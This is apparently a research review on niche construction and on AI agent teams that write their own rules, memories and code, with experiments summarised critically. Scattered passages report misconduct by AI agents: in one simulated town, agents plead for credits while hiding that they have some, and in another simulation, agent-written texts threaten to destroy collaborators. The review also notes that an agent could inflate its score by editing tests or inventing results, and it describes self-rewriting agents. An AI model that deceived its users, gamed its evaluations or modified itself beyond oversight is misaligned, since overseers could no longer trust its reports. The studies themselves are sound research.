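|---|---|---|
| Niche construction | Changes its environment | A buzzard builds a nest |
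| Niche choice | Selects an environment | A dark grasshopper settles on dark ground |
| Niche conformance | Changes itself in response to the environment | A water flea grows spines when predators are likely |

In the grasshopper study, researchers painted some of the insects. Those painted dark preferred dark ground whatever their natural colour, which shows that they chose ground to match how they looked.

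Trappes and colleagues think their scheme settles part of the dispute. They agree with the sceptics that all three activities are mostly products of past selection, and with the advocates that individuals can alter the selection they experience. Whether a particular activity sends evolution in a new direction then becomes a question for research. They accept that other disagreements will remain, such as whether evolutionary theory should centre on genes.

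Clark and colleagues instead see good reason to keep one broad term, since building and choosing had similar effects on selection in their data. That may be reasonable for nests that buffer the weather, but the difference between building and choosing matters a great deal for groups. Suppose cooperation is common in villages with canals. Canals might favour cooperation, cooperative people might move to villages that have them, or people might become more cooperative once they live beside one. Only in the first case would the canal sustain the organisation by selection.

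The three can be hard to separate, as in California harvester ants. Some queens accept other queens when starting a nest, while others kill them, so some colonies have several unrelated queens and others have one. Trappes and colleagues class tolerance and killing as niche construction, because they change the queen's social environment, and the decision to join other queens as niche choice. Counting the colonies with several queens could not show how much construction and choice each contributed.

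### Four ways to test a structure

A good test has to separate the structure from the individuals that built it and from the work of building it. There are four ways to do this, and each rules out a different mistake.

The simplest test is to remove the structure and compare individuals that live in organised groups with those that don't, both with and without it. Suppose that group members average 12 offspring and loners 8 when the structure is there. If removing it reduces these averages to 9 and 5, the structure benefits everyone, but the gap is still 4, so it doesn't favour group life in particular. If they fall to 8 and 7, the gap shrinks from 4 to 1, so the structure favours living in groups. Researchers have to measure reproduction as well as the immediate damage.

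Researchers can swap structures between groups that are organised differently to test whether a group needs its own structure or would do as well with another group's, which removing a structure can't show. If a group takes on the previous builders' organisation after the swap, the structure probably shapes the organisation, but if nothing changes, the members probably bring their organisation with them. The experimenter also decides who goes where, so individuals can't choose the place that suits them. It would still take several generations to tell whether the newcomers had merely adjusted or selection had changed them.

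Blocking inheritance tests whether it matters that the structure outlasts the generation that built it. Each generation builds as usual, but the experimenter removes what it built before the next one arrives. If the organisation persists just as well, each generation's own building is enough and the ecological inheritance adds nothing.

The last test is a sham control, like a placebo in medicine. Members do all the work of building, but the experimenter cancels the structure's effect. Suppose that non-builders average 10 offspring, builders average 12, and sham builders average 9. Comparing builders with non-builders shows only the net benefit of 2. The sham control shows that the structure adds 3 offspring and the labour of building it removes 1. If sham builders do as well as real ones, the structure provides no benefit. Running the sham control in both groups and loners would show whether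 the structure benefits groups more.

### A sham control that found nothing

Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, ran a sham control in an artificial-life simulation. In the simulation, 512 simple agents live on a 128 by 128 grid where chemicals react and spread. At each step an agent can move, secrete a chemical or do nothing. The simulation never scores the agents' performance, but it rejects offspring whose genomes would take too much energy to run. In an earlier version, the agents kept evolving in 7 of 12 runs, and in each of those the complexity of their behaviour levelled off at about the same point.

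Sharma hypothesised that agents would exceed this ceiling if they could change their surroundings by secreting a chemical. Each secretion used 0.05 units of energy. In the sham version, agents lost the same amount of energy but the program did not add the chemical to the grid. Each version had ten runs of 50,000 generations.

The chemical built up to an average level of 0.48 in the real version and stayed at zero in the sham. Yet the complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 in both, and their behaviour grew no more complex in either. Without the sham for comparison, researchers could easily have assumed that the chemical mattered because it built up.

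Sharma concludes only that niche construction was not enough to raise the ceiling when agents had a simple kind of genome. When Sharma gave the agents a more flexible genome and protected new types from immediate competition, the real and sham versions began to differ in genome size and number of species. Those tests were preliminary, with four starting conditions and 5,000 generations.

The null result would be stronger if the study had checked that the chemical could affect the agents at all. Sharma describes agents that sense two background chemicals and their own energy, but doesn't say whether they could also sense the chemical they secreted, or whether it changed their chances of survival. If they couldn't sense it and it didn't affect their survival, the real and sham versions were bound to give the same result. The study also measured the complexity of behaviour, so it can't show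 whether secretion would help to maintain a group.

### When inherited structures do harm

In *Evolution of Complex Niche-Constructing Behaviors and Ecological Inheritance of Adaptive Structures*, Chiba, Suzuki and Arita (2020) varied how long built objects lasted. Their simulated prey live in a two-dimensional world with gravity and can place boxes and boards to shelter from a predator. Each prey animal faces a predator for 200 seconds and loses about one point out of ten each time it is caught. Prey with higher scores are more likely to become parents.

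Offspring could inherit their parent's objects, but each object first had a 1%, 10% or 100% chance of vanishing, so at 100% they inherited none. Separately, offspring started either where their parent had ended up or at a fixed point. Chiba and colleagues ran each combination five times for 1,000 generations, with a limit of 10, 20, 30 or 40 objects.

Inheriting objects made the prey do worse. Offspring that started at the fixed point were often outside their parent's shelter and could not get in, so the predator caught them repeatedly. Old objects may also have counted towards the limit, leaving offspring with fewer to place. Prey did better if they inherited the parent's position along with the objects, because they then started inside the shelter. But they did best when they inherited only the position and had to build from nothing.

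Inheritance still affected what evolved. Most prey that inherited only a position built shelters against the fixed blocks of the landscape. When objects lasted as well, more prey enclosed themselves completely with boxes and boards. A test of whether inherited structures change evolution would therefore give a positive result in this simulation, but a test of whether they help would not.

The prey live alone and building takes no energy, so this isn't a model of a group sharing the work. It does show that a test of inheritance must account for where the heirs are. The same mound walls may affect a termite that hatches inside them very differently from one that arrives from elsewhere. Scheiner (2022) found a related problem in a model of habitat construction. Selection worked against construction when organisms' movements did not match how conditions varied from place to place.

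### How the real cases stand

Of the studies of bacteria, insects and institutions described so far, those on bacteria come closest to passing any of the four tests.

| Test | Bacteria | Insects | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the structure | Passed in some surroundings | Shows only that colonies need mounds now | Suggestive, but other things changed too |
| Swap it between groups | No example | Termites move into old mounds, without a controlled comparison | Villages copy rules, without a controlled comparison |
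| Block its inheritance | No example | No example | No example |
| Charge for building but cancel the effect | Approximate versions | No example | No example |

Deleting the genes for matrix is a removal test, but the mutants also stop spending resources on making it. The comparison between soft and firm agar comes closer to a sham control, because matrix producers spent resources on polymer on both surfaces but outcompeted non-producers only on the soft one. A true sham would leave everything else about the surface unchanged. The result for *Salmonella* in gently shaken liquid is similarly suggestive, since the matrix was of little use there.

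The idea is much harder to test in termites. In Korb's experiments, the wood was food as well as shelter. A feasible test of inheritance would randomly assign founding pairs to old mounds or bare ground, then count how many colonies survived. This could show whether old mounds favour species that form large colonies over those that form small ones, but not whether they favour colony life itself, because there are no solitary termites for comparison.

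Among the studies of human institutions, the experiment in which people chose between groups with and without penalties had better controls than Bali's accidental removal test. But it was designed to test choice, so it can't separate the effect of penalties from the effect of the kind of people who moved towards them. Assigning people to groups at random would separate the two. For a sham control, the experimenters could charge players for penalties that never reached the free riders, though the players would probably notice soon.

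All four tests are much easier when the structure is a text file, as it often is for teams of AI agents, because an experimenter can copy, delete or replace the file in seconds.

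## What do teams of AI agents now write for themselves?

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with software that gives it instructions, carries out the actions it requests, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. This software, called the harness, includes the agent's prompts, tools, memory and workflow code. *Harness^2* (2026) summarises the relationship as "Agent = Model + Harness". AI researchers also call a harness a scaffold, but this is largely unrelated to the ecological scaffolds that give groups of cells their Darwinian properties.

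*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a harness into four parts. The first assembles the model's input at each step and shortens old material. The second controls the order of work, for example by stopping an agent that keeps repeating a failed command. The third turns the model's text into actions, such as editing a file. The fourth checks the work before the agent stops.

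A small change to a harness can noticeably improve an agent's results. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fixed software bugs but often saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Adding a check before submission could raise the share of bugs fixed by more than 2% with the same model.

A team has one more layer. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, write each agent aᵢ as a model plus a harness, and a collective of n agents as

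A = ({a₁, …, aₙ}, Π),

where Π stands for the agents' roles, their lines of communication and their division of labour. This is the team's collective organisation. The collective changes whenever an agent or Π changes. Three copies of one model can therefore work as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer if their harnesses give them different instructions. Telling the reviewer to run every test, or letting the programmer write to the reviewer directly, reorganises the team without retraining any model.

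In early teams such as MetaGPT (2023), people wrote the roles and the order of work, and neither changed during a run. Some newer systems let agents revise both.

### Code, memory and roles

Orchestration code determines which agent acts, when, and on whose output. A few lines might send a programmer's work to a reviewer and return it if a test fails. Developers usually write the first version, but a coding agent can then edit it, and later agents may read the code to improve it further. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping an edit only if the new code runs and does no worse on a separate set of tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores an alternative in which agents inspect one another's code and combine compatible changes, without using task scores to choose among them.

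A memory store is a set of files or a database that agents write and that later agents or sessions read. It might hold a list of failed attempts or a procedure that worked. Agents usually add entries during or after a task, but a later agent sees an entry only if the harness includes it in the instructions or the agent looks it up. Entries often stay until something removes them, so an entry's survival is weak evidence of its value. Shah and Kathrotia warn that instruction files can fill up with contradictory rules when agents add a new one after every failure. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) count storage as self-improvement only if a later agent uses what an earlier one stored and a comparison shows that it helped.

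A role definition is the text and settings that specify what one agent may do. The text might be an instruction to review code without editing it, while the settings list the tools the agent can use. The agent reads the text, and the surrounding software applies the settings. People, the agent itself or a supervising agent can write both, and a supervising agent often decides whether to keep a role.

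The same rule can take any of these forms. To require a review before submission, a team could use code that blocks unreviewed work, a note in a shared file or a line in the programmer's role. Code can enforce the rule, but a note or a role works only if the model follows it.

### Meta-Team: reviewing a finished task

Meta-Team, which Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve as a Team*, presented in May, stores most of what its agents learn as plain text. When a task ends, the agents receive their submitted answer and an evaluator's verdict. They then revise their files in three stages:

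1. Each agent reviews its own work. It can ask teammates how its output affected them, and it writes lessons or reusable procedures into its own files.
2. Each pair of agents that exchanged messages rereads them. The two agents update their profiles of each other, including strengths, weaknesses and reliability, and add notes on working together.
3. Agents suggest changes to the team. One agent acts as chairman and decides whether to add or remove a role, or to revise the constitution, a set of shared instructions that every member reads.

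In one task, the team had a spreadsheet of books and the dates when somebody had started and finished each one. It had to find which book the person read most slowly, in words per day. A file agent calculated how many days each book took, and a web agent looked up the word counts. For some obscure books, the web agent found only estimates and passed them on without saying they were estimates. The estimate for the correct book was too high, so the team chose another.

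In an invented example, a 60,000-word book read in 30 days is read at 2,000 words a day. If its length is wrongly estimated at 90,000 words, the rate rises to 3,000, and a book read at 2,500 words a day wrongly looks slower.

Neither agent's record showed an obvious mistake. During the second stage, the planner asked about the word count for the correct book because it looked suspiciously high, and the web agent confirmed that it was an estimate. As chairman, the planner then added a rule to the constitution requiring agents to label any figure they look up with its source and their confidence in it, and to recheck doubtful figures before using them in an important calculation. The planner could trace the error partly because the evaluator had told the team the correct answer.

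Before Meta-Team saves a change, it checks that the change fits the agent's role, needs only tools that exist, has a valid format and stays within budget. These checks can catch a broken edit, but they don't measure whether the edit will improve later work.

To measure that, Hao and colleagues let teams revise themselves on about 20 tasks from each of nine sets, then froze the files and tested the teams on other tasks. Across the nine sets, the revised teams scored 62.7 on average, compared with 56.1 for the original teams and 56.8 for a single agent. The improvement over the original teams was statistically reliable in six of the nine sets.

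The researchers also switched off each stage in turn for two sets of tasks.

| Version of the team | Score on software tasks | Score on research questions |
|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| All revisions | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| No lessons for individual agents | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| No notes on teammates | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| No changes to the roster or constitution | 51.9 | 52.1 |

Lessons for individual agents made the largest difference in both sets. Without them, the changes to teamwork still raised the software score by 7.7 points, but the research score was 1.6 points below the original team's. That drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no evidence that reorganising the team alone would have improved the research score.

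On tasks involving very long documents and records, a team of four agents added two workers. When the researchers later restricted the team to two agents, its success rate was 3.6 points lower than with all six. The full team cost about 30% more to run. Growing the team therefore helped on these tasks, though this comparison can't isolate the effect of the two added workers.

### Evolving Agent Teams: advice that three teams ignored

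Meta-Team revises itself between tasks. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system of the same name that redesigns a team repeatedly during one long task. When a team finishes its run, or at fixed intervals, a supervisor agent reviews what went wrong, invents roles, and decides how the next team's agents will work together and where they will record their findings. All the teams share a file system containing the code, the testing tools, earlier teams' reports, a document of lessons and the supervisor's own notes.

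In the main example, the agents had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, for a step in generating text with the language model DeepSeek-V3. The chip has instructions for multiplying matrices quickly, called WGMMA, but they are hard to use correctly. The first team, a single agent, gave up on them and wrote simpler, slower code.

The supervisor responded by adding a shared file of lessons and a "Disciplinarian", an agent that blocked any change that didn't use the fast instructions. The next kernel ran at less than half the speed of the first, so a rule that kept only faster versions would have discarded it, but it was the first correct kernel to use WGMMA.

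The kernel also had to use these instructions for a second matrix multiplication, and several teams failed at this. The fourth team recommended keeping one of the inputs in registers, the small, very fast storage next to the chip's processing units. But it put this in its own report, not in the shared lessons, and the fifth, sixth and seventh teams all ignored it. The sixth team assigned one agent solely to this problem, and that agent concluded that the approach was a dead end.

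After the seventh team, the supervisor identified the loss of knowledge between teams as the biggest weakness in the process. The shared lessons recorded the results of individual experiments, but not advice that drew on several of them. The supervisor created a role, the "Knowledge Integrator", to combine the findings in a file called SYNTHESIS.md, and required all later teams to read it.

The eighth team raised the kernel's score only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, but the recommended method worked in a separate test. The ninth team built that method into the kernel, which allowed further improvements, and another round of work then made the kernel 32% faster.

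The fourth team's report was already in the file system when the next three teams started work, so preserving it wasn't enough. Unlike termites, which can't avoid the walls of their mound, an agent can leave a file unopened. The supervisor added a role, a file and a reading requirement at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which of them made the difference.

Role definitions can also keep agents from combining what they know. Cao and colleagues tried a fixed team with a planner, a hardware researcher, an implementer and a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time. The researcher knew how the chip needed data to be arranged, but the implementer arranged it incorrectly. All four agents had permission to read the code, but none inspected the relevant part. Their instructions encouraged them to answer one another's questions instead of checking one another's work.

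### How much faster was the evolving team?

Cao and colleagues compared the kernels with an expert-written one on 47 realistic workloads. For the same spending on AI models, the evolving team's kernel reached 0.74 times the expert kernel's speed, while a single agent's reached 0.51 times. They ran each system twice and reported its better result.

Choosing the better run probably doesn't explain the difference. In a separate comparison with an $800 limit, the evolving team reached 0.72 and 0.69 in its two runs, while the single agent had levelled off between 0.44 and 0.51, though two runs are very few. With more money and over 100 team configurations, the system reached 1.21 times the expert kernel's speed and was faster on 36 of the 47 workloads. The scores of 0.50 and 0.51 in the story of the ignored advice come from this longer run. They appear to be measured against a stricter baseline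 that leaves out some of the expert kernel's preparation time, so they aren't directly comparable with the single agent's 0.51.

The comparison with the fixed team should show how much the redesigns contributed, but it is hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues give the fixed team's result as 55% of expert speed in one place and 31% in another. They also ran the fixed team only once, and with a newer model than the evolving team used.

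Later tests with newer models suggest that a team's advantage depends on the task. On a kernel for an AMD chip, the evolving team made the code 2.13 times as fast as the reference after spending $300, while a single agent reached 1.65 times. In another test, both started with software that an earlier team had made about three times as fast. After spending $200, the team had improved it by a further 5.6% and the single agent by 4.7%.

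During the AMD task, the agents also discovered that the tests people had supplied let certain bugs through. They added a stricter check, which every later kernel had to pass.

### Keeping rules with the right team

Inherited rules can harm a team when its work changes. In *EvoTeam*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) moved Meta-Team teams to a different kind of task and let them continue revising themselves. These teams did worse than ones that had learned only from the new tasks. One inherited rule required the file agent to report its findings to the planner and then finish. That made sense for answering questions, but on a programming task it could end the work before any agent had written or tested the code.

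EvoTeam, the system they built in response, keeps a library of teams, each with its own rules for working together. For each task, a language model selects a suitable team or creates a new one. A new team enters the library only if a reviewing model judges that the team's members can cover the work and that the arrangement could work for other tasks. Agents keep their skills when they move between teams, but the interaction rules stay with the team that developed them.

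EvoTeam averaged 58.9 and Meta-Team 58.3 when they learned from one set of tasks at a time. When they learned from a mixture of task sets, EvoTeam scored 59.6 and Meta-Team fell to 55.6. Separate rules therefore seem to matter mainly when a system does several kinds of work.

### Rewriting the agent's own program

Most of what these teams write for themselves is text, but other systems let an agent edit the program that runs it. The idea is much older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are usually impractical, so newer systems test their changes instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, rewrote its own coding agent, but people had written the procedure for deciding what to improve.

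Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable too. The work first appeared in March, and the latest version dates from November. A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including the meta agent itself. The starting instruction simply tells it to modify any part of the code. One round goes like this:

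1. Outside software chooses one or more programs from an archive, which begins with a single simple program.
2. Each chosen program writes a modified copy of itself.
3. The outside software tests the copies on a set of tasks.
4. It adds every copy that runs to the archive, including those with low scores.

A program's chance of being chosen is proportional to

w = s/(1 + n), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − α_mid))).

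Here α is the program's score, α_mid is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of working copies the program has already produced. A program that scores 0.1 above α_mid has a weight of about 0.73 if it has produced no copies, but only 0.18 once it has produced three. At that point, it is less likely to be chosen than a program that scores exactly α_mid and has produced no copies, which has a weight of 0.5. Reducing a program's weight as it produces copies stops the search from relying entirely on one successful program.

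In one set of tasks, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.71 on papers the system had not used for learning. The starting score exaggerates the improvement, because the first program failed to give its answers in the required format. In a second set, designing rewards for training a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

Both the editable meta agent and the archive mattered. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original meta agent throughout, the scores were only 0 for the papers and 0.21 for the robot. When each new program replaced its predecessor instead of joining an archive, the scores were 0 and 0.12. In some of the full runs, the programs gave themselves a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance, neither of which the first version had.

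A hyperagent is a single agent, not a team, but the archive gives these programs all three Darwinian properties, since they are separate, produce copies and resemble their parents. People supply the archive and the rule for choosing parents, much as the experimenters supplied the vials and transfers for the *Pseudomonas* mats. Zhang and colleagues kept this rule fixed in their main experiments but let the programs change it in some preliminary tests.

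In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent edits all the source code that runs it, called its harness. As memory, it stores notes beside the code on how the harness has evolved. A fixed interface outside that code still calls the model, executes commands and records each run.

### What people still supply

Edit permissions are especially important for scoring. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping tests and logs in storage that agents can read but not change, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by altering the test or inventing results. Hao and colleagues say Meta-Team cannot change the tools, the evaluators, the software behind the memory or the models.

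| | Meta-Team | Evolving Agent Teams | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role definitions | People write the first ones, and agents revise, add or remove them | The supervisor writes them, following a prompt from people | People write a simple program, which can rewrite its own instructions |
| Memory stores | Agents write the notes, and people supply the storage | The supervisor and the teams write them | Programs can add their own |
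| Orchestration | People write the messaging software, and agents choose members and revise shared rules | The supervisor plans how each team works | Programs can rewrite their own steps, but not the main selection process |
| Models | People | People | People |
| Tasks | People | People | People |
| Scoring | People | People, with an extra check from one team | People |
| Budget | People | People | People |
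| What people allow the agents to edit | Prompts, skills, notes, roster and constitution | Team design, shared files and the code they are improving | The whole agent program, but not the tests |

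## Do self-written rules, roles and memories keep AI teams organised?

In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski write that today's AI agents "are niche constructors" and give three examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits codebases, which changes what it can do in them later. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, gives robots new skills that other agents can then use. AI agents made 110 code improvements in 12 hours to nanochat, a small project for training language models, and such work changes how later models are made.

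Baciak and colleagues are more cautious than the phrase suggests. They see these cases as a stronger form of an existing trend, and think AI systems have not yet begun to redesign their own architectures and goals in a closed loop. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, notes that text written by models enters later training data, so models partly create the world that their successors learn to predict.

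This broad claim is reasonable. A codebase with good tests is easier for the next agent to work on, and people may then use that agent more. But the March paper doesn't measure whether such changes affect which agents people keep using. It also doesn't show that these changes favour teams. Tidy code helps the team that tidied it, but it also helps a lone agent, a human programmer or a rival company's agent.

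Teams that write their own rules, roles and memories are better candidates and meet the easier conditions for a collective. Several agents usually contribute to the files, although one chairman or supervisor often makes the final decision and people write the first version. Later agents can also read the files, although the kernel-writing teams showed that they may not do so.

AI teams don't have offspring in the ordinary sense, so the condition about favouring the organisation must be adapted. W(organised) could be how often people or software start, copy or extend teams that divide up their work, and W(other) could be the same for agents that work alone. A shared file favours teamwork only if it increases W(organised) − W(other).

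### AGORA: the same agents under different social rules

*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) compared self-revising teams with agents that worked and revised themselves alone. Its system, AGORA, keeps Meta-Team's three stages, in which agents revise their own files, their notes on teammates and the team itself. The experimenters imposed one of four sets of social rules on this process.

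| Structure | What agents share about each other | Who decides on changes to the team |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Anyone may propose a change, and the team keeps every proposal |
| Collaboration | As much as possible, with teammates checking the notes | Teammates, by counting support and opposition |
| Conformity | Little, and they defer to teammates' views of themselves | The chairman alone |
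| Competition | Little, but they see one another's scores | The chairman, after hearing reviews, and the top scorer becomes the next chairman |

Hwang and colleagues combined these structures with three kinds of team. The first ran entirely on a weak model and the second entirely on a strong one. The third, a mixed team, used the strong model only for the role that did the most important work, and its chairman ran on the weak model.

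The agents learned in one of three ways. With Meta-Team's method, they rewrote their own instructions. With SkillOpt, a strong model used graded attempts to write a skills document for each role. With MemRL, each role had a bank of memories, and a memory's value rose when a task that used it succeeded and fell when one failed. The tasks were web questions (GAIA), software work on large codebases (LoCoBench) and numerical questions about documents (OfficeQA Pro). Combining three teams, three ways of learning and three sets of tasks gave 27 settings, each tested under all four structures.

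Teams that revised themselves without an imposed structure rarely improved much. In 23 of the 27 settings they gained at most 4.3 points, and in 11 of those their scores fell. In 17 of the 27, the team did worse than a single strong agent that had learned in the same way. With the best structure, however, the mixed team scored 74.2 on web questions, 25 points more than the strong agent that had learned alone. For every combination of tasks and learning method, at least one team with an imposed structure beat that agent, though in one case by only 2.2 points.

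No structure was best everywhere, as four of the 27 settings show.

| Team, tasks and way of learning | Before | None | Collaboration | Conformity | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, web questions, SkillOpt | 48.3 | 51.7 | 62.5 | 50.8 | 74.2 |
| All strong, software, SkillOpt | 63.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 83.8 |
| All weak, software, Meta-Team | 52.9 | 43.4 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 22.6 |
| Mixed, document questions, SkillOpt | 17.2 | 21.5 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 15.1 |

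Hwang and colleagues report that the best imposed structure beat having none in 24 of the 27 settings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they picked the best of three structures after seeing the scores. If the structures made no difference, the best of three would still beat having none about three quarters of the time, or in about 20 settings. The difference was statistically significant in seven settings, and they call even those tests optimistic. They also ran the revision process only once per condition, so luck could explain part of a large gain.

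### When the team shrinks to its leader

In the most successful teams, the most capable member took charge and the others did less. The mixed team for web questions was first chaired by a weak planner, which passed tasks to a strong web agent. Under competition, the web agent became chairman and did most of the work itself. The average number of active agents per task fell from 2.76 to 1.38 with SkillOpt, and to 1.01 with Meta-Team's method.

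The all-strong software team shrank even more clearly. Under conformity, it adopted a rule that the planner should write the code and removed the developer within two rounds. The average number of active agents per task fell from 3.20 to 1.00, while the score rose from 63.0 to 87.2. The team wrote the rule itself, and the rule lasted and governed later work. But it favoured one agent working alone, the opposite of what the claim about collectives requires.

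Teams did keep dividing the work where that removed a bottleneck. In the mixed software team, weak agents read the long codebase for the strong developer. Even before any revision, this team ran out of time in 5.4% of sessions, compared with 12.8% for the strong agent alone. In every revised version of this team that Hwang and colleagues traced, an average of four or more agents stayed active. The time limit may have exaggerated the advantage of small teams elsewhere. Each session was limited to 15 minutes, and up to six sessions shared the same graphics chips, so extra agents could slow everything down.

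Competition often promoted the wrong member. Only the mixed teams had a stronger model to promote, and they changed chairman seven times under competition, with the strong model getting the job twice. In two other teams, a file agent became chairman because it had succeeded at its only scored task.

AGORA also has a check that can reverse changes to the team. The old and new versions attempt the same 20 problems, which the system keeps separate from those used for learning and final testing. For example, when the old team solves 10, the system discards the changes only if the new team solves 8 or fewer. Hwang and colleagues chose this loose standard because rerunning the same team changed the outcome on about a third of the problems.

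The check therefore stops some bad changes but lets many through. Suppose the old team solves 10 and all the problems are equally hard. A change that makes no real difference has a 25% chance of being reversed, and one that cuts the true success rate from 50% to 40% has a 40% chance of being kept. A separate limit on the number of changes per round seems to matter too. In early runs without it, teams that began with six roles grew to as many as 17, so self-revision doesn't always shrink a team.

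Hwang and colleagues call the social rules "scaffolding", developmental psychologists' term for help that a learner later does without. They have some evidence that the leaders learned from their teams. The web agent that became chairman succeeded on 35 test attempts that the same model failed after learning alone, while the reverse happened 5 times.

But AGORA never withdrew the imposed structure and let the team continue revising itself. The same rules applied in every round, and the follow-up experiments changed only the models or which roles were strong, so AGORA can't show endogenization. The experimenters supplied the rules that helped, and in some of the best results hardly any team remained.

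### TerraLingua: texts that outlive their authors

Unlike AGORA's agents, those in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation released in March, can die and have offspring. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they must find food and can live for at most 100 steps. An agent can spend energy to create another, which inherits its personality scores with small random changes. Agents can also leave texts on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. The texts include food maps, plans for sharing energy and guides to who should do what.

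Some of these texts conflicted over how to organise the group. Late in one run, an agent ordered everybody to report to a "command hub". Other texts then called for independence and free collaboration, and a later order threatened to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. Texts can therefore pass on a dispute about how to organise, just as they can pass on a settled arrangement.

In the most useful comparison, agents could still write the texts, but nobody could see or use them afterwards, much as in a sham control. Each condition had five runs of up to 3,000 steps.

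| Condition | Average survival of the population, in steps | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with readable texts and scarce food | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Unreadable texts | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| No encouragement in the instructions | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |

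Groups were more organised when agents could read the texts. Collective memory and division of labour were lowest in the condition where nobody could read them, and the agents there split into the most communities, 16.6 on average. In general, about 41% of the agents in a text's own community read it, compared with 6% of other agents.

Some of this difference may come from the method. *TerraLingua* identifies communities partly by who exchanged texts, and gives a text exchange ten times the weight of a message. Without texts, those links disappear, so communities will tend to look looser. A language model also judged whether groups showed division of labour.

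Yet populations lasted about 35% longer when the texts were unreadable, probably because the agents had less to read. Populations also died out sooner when agents were shown more of the past, even though this should have given them useful information. A fairer control would replace the texts with irrelevant ones of the same length.

The simulation provides real ecological inheritance, because populations lasted many times longer than any one agent could live and newcomers could read texts written by agents that had died. The paper links this to niche construction, but it doesn't report whether agents in organised groups left more offspring than loners, or whether readable texts increased any such advantage. The agents reproduce individually, and the program sets the rules for how their personalities change.

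### Emergence World: writing laws and keeping order

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days each. Every town had ten agents, the same starting constitution and the same laws against theft, violence and arson. Agents could die if they ran out of energy, and with a 70% vote they could change the rules, punish an agent or create a new one. The towns differed only in the models that ran the agents.

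| Model | Survivors | Articles added to the constitution | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Rose steadily throughout |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 15 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | Rose quickly until everybody died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Few |

The Claude town alone doesn't show that writing rules keeps a society orderly. The Gemini agents all survived while crime kept rising, and the mixed town wrote more articles than the Gemini agents did but lost seven members. The towns that added no articles may have collapsed before they could write any. All the Grok agents were dead within four days. The Claude agents might also have obeyed the original laws without adding any. They were not entirely honest, either. In 18 confirmed cases, an agent pleaded for credits while hiding that it still had some.

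Akkil and colleagues warn that they show one representative run per town, and that adding an article doesn't mean anyone follows it. Removing the new articles halfway through a run would be a better test.

Agents' behaviour may depend as much on the other agents around them as on their rules. In the all-Grok town, 4.6% of actions broke an explicit rule, compared with 0.4% for Grok agents in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the behaviour of the surrounding agents. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and other conditions there also differed.

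No town produced a new generation. The mixed town came closest when its agents approved a new member called Lux. They prepared a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, who never appeared. Across all five towns, the agents added only two tools, which they used nine times in total.

### Wiping, editing and swapping memories

Editing an agent's files gives better evidence that they affect its behaviour. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes. The world had enough blocks for two towers, but an agent could make more by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's memory, it built two towers on average instead of six. Its scores on three other goals didn't change.

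*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to a swap. Researchers exchanged memory stores between agents but left their personas (character descriptions) unchanged. In one test, they paused a simulated world and gave an agent they call authoritarian another agent's memory and conversation history. When the world resumed, the agent took four actions and dealt with six different partners, whereas it did neither in an unchanged copy of the world. Overall, memory had a slightly larger effect than persona.

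These experiments show that memory can change what an individual does and how many others it deals with, but they don't show that one team's files can give another team its division of labour.

Relevant memories don't always help agents more than irrelevant ones. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents doing a series of research tasks received notes from earlier tasks in the same series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. The relevant notes gave three models a better start than the unrelated ones, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but made their progress over time worse. For two of the models tested, relevant and unrelated notes led to similar final gains over having none. If the study had compared relevant notes only with no notes, those gains could have been mistaken for the effect of what the agents had learned.

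Memory seems to help most when old problems return. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that lessons from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 new ones by 9 to 17 points. The lessons could not help where the new tasks no longer contained that kind of failure.

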